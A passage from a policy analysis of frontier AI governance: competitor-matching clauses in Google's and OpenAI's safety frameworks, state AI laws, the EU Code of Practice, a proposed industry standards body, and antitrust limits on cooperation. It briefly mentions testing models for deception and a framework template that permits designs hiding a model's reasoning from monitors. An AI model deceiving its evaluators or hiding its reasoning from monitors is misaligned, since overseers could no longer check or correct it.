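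### Whether outsiders would notice if a company used its exception

Use of OpenAI's section 4.3 should be easier to track than use of any other competitor clause, because OpenAI would have to announce it. OpenAI's account of Astra contains no such announcement. But OpenAI's section 4.2 and Google's framework don't require one, so the lack of an announcement is much stronger evidence that OpenAI has not used section 4.3 than that neither company has ever let a rival's weak safeguards influence a decision.

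Searching Google's publications for the names of its competitors does not solve this problem. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit, looked for nine such names in the text of Argon's model card and three of Google's posts. It found none, because Google showed the rival models only in images of its benchmark results. The search covered documents about what Argon can do, not the safety report. It would also miss a phrase such as "similar models", which Google's framework uses for competitors.

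Security is the hardest area to check, and also the one where the matching rule gives Google the most freedom. Google stated in the Deep Think card that its protection met RAND's level 2. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it listed measures such as access controls, physical security and threat detection, but gave no RAND level. That list doesn't show how Google's security compared with its rivals'.

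Google has also become vaguer about who makes these decisions. In the Deep Think card, Google said that an internal body, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, made release decisions. Three months later, it said only that Gemini 3 Pro's launch had gone through its "internal decision making processes". If someone in those discussions had argued that a safeguard was pointless because a competitor lacked it, Google would not have had to say so in the published report.

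## Whether law and shared standards can supply the missing adoption

A law that made every developer adopt the same safeguards would remove Google's reason to worry about acting alone. None of the main laws on frontier AI does this. Three American states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but let each developer decide how much protection is enough. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to setting a minimum, and it restricts comparisons with other models.

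| | Minimum level of safeguards? | Must a company follow its own framework? | May rivals' conduct count when it accepts a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Yes | Not addressed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes | Not addressed |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No | Yes, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Not addressed |
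| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | Partly, mainly for security | Yes | Only in narrow cases |

### State laws and the exceptions companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations and protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't require any particular security level. A company that promises level 4 security for its most dangerous models and one that promises level 2 can both comply if each keeps its promise.

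Version 2.0 of Google's framework said that adoption of its protocols might depend on others, but Google removed that sentence a week before the governor signed SB 53. If the sentence had still been there when the law took effect, Google could have dropped a protocol and argued that it was following its framework. California's attorney general might have replied that a plan Google can abandon at will doesn't explain how the company manages risk.

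The same difficulty remains with the peer-comparison tests. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to meet the California law and matches a rival's weak security, as the framework allows, it has kept its commitments. A company can also lower its standards if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

One definition in SB 53 limits comparisons with rivals. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook or a web page. A competitor's chatbot doesn't count. Google similarly measured Gemini 3 Pro against the web. But the definition only determines which risks the law covers, and a company may still consider rivals when it decides whether its safeguards against those risks are adequate.

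New York nearly set a minimum standard in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The law now requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

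That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so a developer could find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to install level 4 security. Bad publicity or a victim's lawsuit would probably worry the developer more.

Illinois's law may do the most to expose companies' undisclosed comparisons with rivals. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could ask whether a company judged its security adequate only because a competitor's was no better, which outsiders can't learn from Google's published reports. But if the company's framework allowed that reasoning, the auditor would have no violation to report.

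Companies can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law makes them follow. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, it said its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53 still covers those extra practices in part, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But keeping two documents makes it harder to tell which promises a court would enforce.

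### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to protect the models adequately. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

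Companies that sign the Code agree to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they write most of the criteria themselves. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, a hypothetical developer must reach RAND's security level 3 before it builds a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. That is stricter than Google's level 2+. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these risk tiers or mitigations, and says developers are free to adopt others.

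The Code is firmer on security. It requires signatories to protect their models against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, roughly the people Google's level 2+ is meant to stop. Unlike Google's matching rule, the Code doesn't let a company do less because a rival's security is weak.

The security commitment has one exception based on other companies' models. A signatory is exempt for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as Google's, but the exemption is much narrower because it applies only if another developer has actually published the weights of a more capable model.

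The template also shows how such a framework could include an exception for competition. METR's hypothetical developer avoids designs that would hide a model's reasoning from its monitors. "[I]f necessary for competitiveness", the developer uses those designs and discloses the risks publicly. Google's corresponding rule does not require this disclosure.

#### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code allows a shortcut for a model that resembles one already found safe. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have passed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two models, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

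The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not open up a materially different route to harm. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities. And it must have no known change, such as weaker safeguards or access to more powerful tools, that could foreseeably increase the risk. If it meets all three, the company can do less work on that risk, for example by skipping the outside evaluators it would otherwise need.

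Google might use the shortcut for a smaller version of Gemini 4 Argon, with Argon as the reference. It could rarely use a competitor's closed model as the reference, because it wouldn't know enough about how that model works.

Under Google's comparison for misuse, a rival's weak safeguards count in favour of a release, since a company can argue that its model does little harm because a dangerous one is already available. Under the Code's shortcut, a company instead argues that its model is safe because it resembles a safe one. A poorly protected rival model couldn't serve as that reference, because there would be good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

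The Code doesn't completely exclude the second argument. Since signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, one of them could try to count only the risk its model adds to that from models rivals have released. It would have to defend that approach to the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks and the reports on each model.

### Setting a standard without a law

The developers could instead agree on a minimum among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Google belongs, has described why they might want to. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* warns that fixed risk standards may be "unsustainable for developers to maintain in the absence of industry-wide or international standards". Google's framework does not mention this burden on the developer.

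The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to show what that baseline is. Google would then have the information about rivals' security that its matching rule requires. But the proposed minimum is no stricter than existing practice, so if all the leading companies were at level 2, each could stay there indefinitely without breaking the commitment. The Forum has not made the suggestion a rule, and its survey of members' policies still quotes the adoption condition that Google has since deleted.

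#### Hassabis's standards body

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed a more powerful institution, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for most of it. At first, they would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

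According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the watchdog's board and hoped the watchdog would be operating by the end of the year. He had spent months discussing the proposal with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories.

A compulsory test would set a common minimum, which a rival's careless release wouldn't lower. But Hassabis's plan wouldn't require level 4 security, which Google's framework emphasizes most. Only the model tests would become compulsory. Laboratories would be "encouraged" to adopt strong internal security, among other good practices, so a model could pass every test and still be stored on a poorly guarded server.

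The companies are now building a weaker version. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Google and Anthropic, according to an AFP report published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

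*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored those standards. The plan is modeled on FINRA, but it doesn't include a government supervisor. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

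Even so, the new authority could supply some of what version 2.0 of Google's framework lacked. It plans to turn the labs' voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. With a written standard and qualified auditors, a company could say exactly what it expected of its rivals and find out whether they had done it.

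Smaller companies suspect motives other than safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. A standard that only the three richest developers can afford would shield them from competitors as well as protect the public from their models. It would also fail as a common rule if the companies it left out refused to follow it.

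### OpenAI's proposals of September and November 2026

OpenAI wants common standards to reach beyond American companies. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for a mechanism to connect national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. The proposal followed talks between the United States and China and preceded Sam Altman's address to the United Nations (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Altman told the Security Council two days later that OpenAI would slow down.

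OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

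Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful laboratories will fall behind. They point to OpenAI's pause in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is fair evidence that restraint puts a laboratory at a disadvantage, though OpenAI gave no figure for the loss.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. This gives companies a number to agree on, unlike the phrase "similar protocols" in Google's old condition.

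Perplexity is an imperfect measure. Scores are comparable only if every company tests on the same text and calculates them the same way. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so two models with equal scores could pose very different levels of danger. Because perplexity measures only ability, a developer would still need another way to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Google and OpenAI currently allow comparisons with rivals when making that judgment.

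In its October policy paper, OpenAI accepted that collective action would need help from governments to change incentives and make monitoring easier, and it promised concrete proposals on pacing. The November post supplies a possible measure, but Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

### The antitrust obstacle

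American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on safeguards. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when rivals agree to limit what they produce. If the leading laboratories agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting the slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

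The subscribers have to show more than several executives saying similar things, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour isn't enough without facts that suggest an agreement. The subscribers may point to private meetings, since The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking before Amodei's appeal. But those talks were about a standards body, and a plan to test models is very different from a promise to delay them.

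Good intentions would not necessarily protect a real agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

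Most of the experts who answered the Chamber, a business lobby, still opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out. Most thought existing law could handle genuine cooperation but would welcome government guidance, such as business review letters. To get one, a company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are informed opinion but can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

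Other lawyers and critics doubt that the companies need a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give them more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and discuss how to organise safety talks until the US government takes charge.

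The September lawsuit shows a limit of guidance. A business review letter tells a company what the Justice Department intends to do, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, which a waiver written into law could do. Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, would probably be enough for a joint security standard, which leaves each company free to build and sell what it likes, but it would reassure companies much less about a coordinated slowdown.

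Antitrust law also affects the choice between Google's present rules and the clearer promise it could have made. When Google matches its rivals' security on its own, it runs little legal risk. If it offered to adopt level 4 once named competitors did the same, and they accepted, a court could examine that agreement. A sensible offer limited to security would probably survive a legal challenge, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer the vaguer wording of the present rules, which does less to encourage other companies to act.

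A legal requirement avoids this problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a bargain with each other. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a common minimum, because it would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

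### Developers the rules don't reach

Even a strict American law would leave out some of the developers whose models matter most to Google's argument. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A Chinese laboratory that gives its model away may earn far less, and an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets there.

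The EU's law applies more widely, at least on paper. It covers any developer that puts a sufficiently capable model on the European market, and developers that publish their model's weights still have to meet the duties on systemic risk. Hassabis likewise wants his tests to cover frontier models from every country, whether open or closed. He told Axios that being tested would carry prestige, which might attract some foreign developers.

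These rules depend on a developer wanting customers in Europe or the United States. Regulators could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested Chinese model, which would keep it from many ordinary businesses, but a criminal could still download it elsewhere and run it on rented or stolen computers. No one can add safeguards to copies that people already have. Hassabis warned in July that within 18 months, open models that no government can control could have today's dangerous hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones.

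Promises haven't closed the gap either. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, and still released GLM-5.2 with weak safeguards.

If "all relevant organisations" means everyone who can build or modify a capable model, the condition can never be met. A single laboratory can defeat it by publishing its weights, and the number of capable laboratories is growing. Google's effectiveness claim would then mean that these safeguards never work, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that they already delay attackers by months.

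The condition is more realistic if an organisation counts as relevant only while its models have the dangerous ability. When an ability first appears, perhaps three or four companies have it, and the companies most likely to be among them are already negotiating over a standards body. They could provide similar protection for the months it takes open models to catch up, after which more organisations would become relevant.

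For level 4 security the group could be smaller still, since the first company to build a model that automates AI research might be the only relevant organisation for a time. Strong security takes time to build, so the companies would have to agree on it before any of them had such a model.
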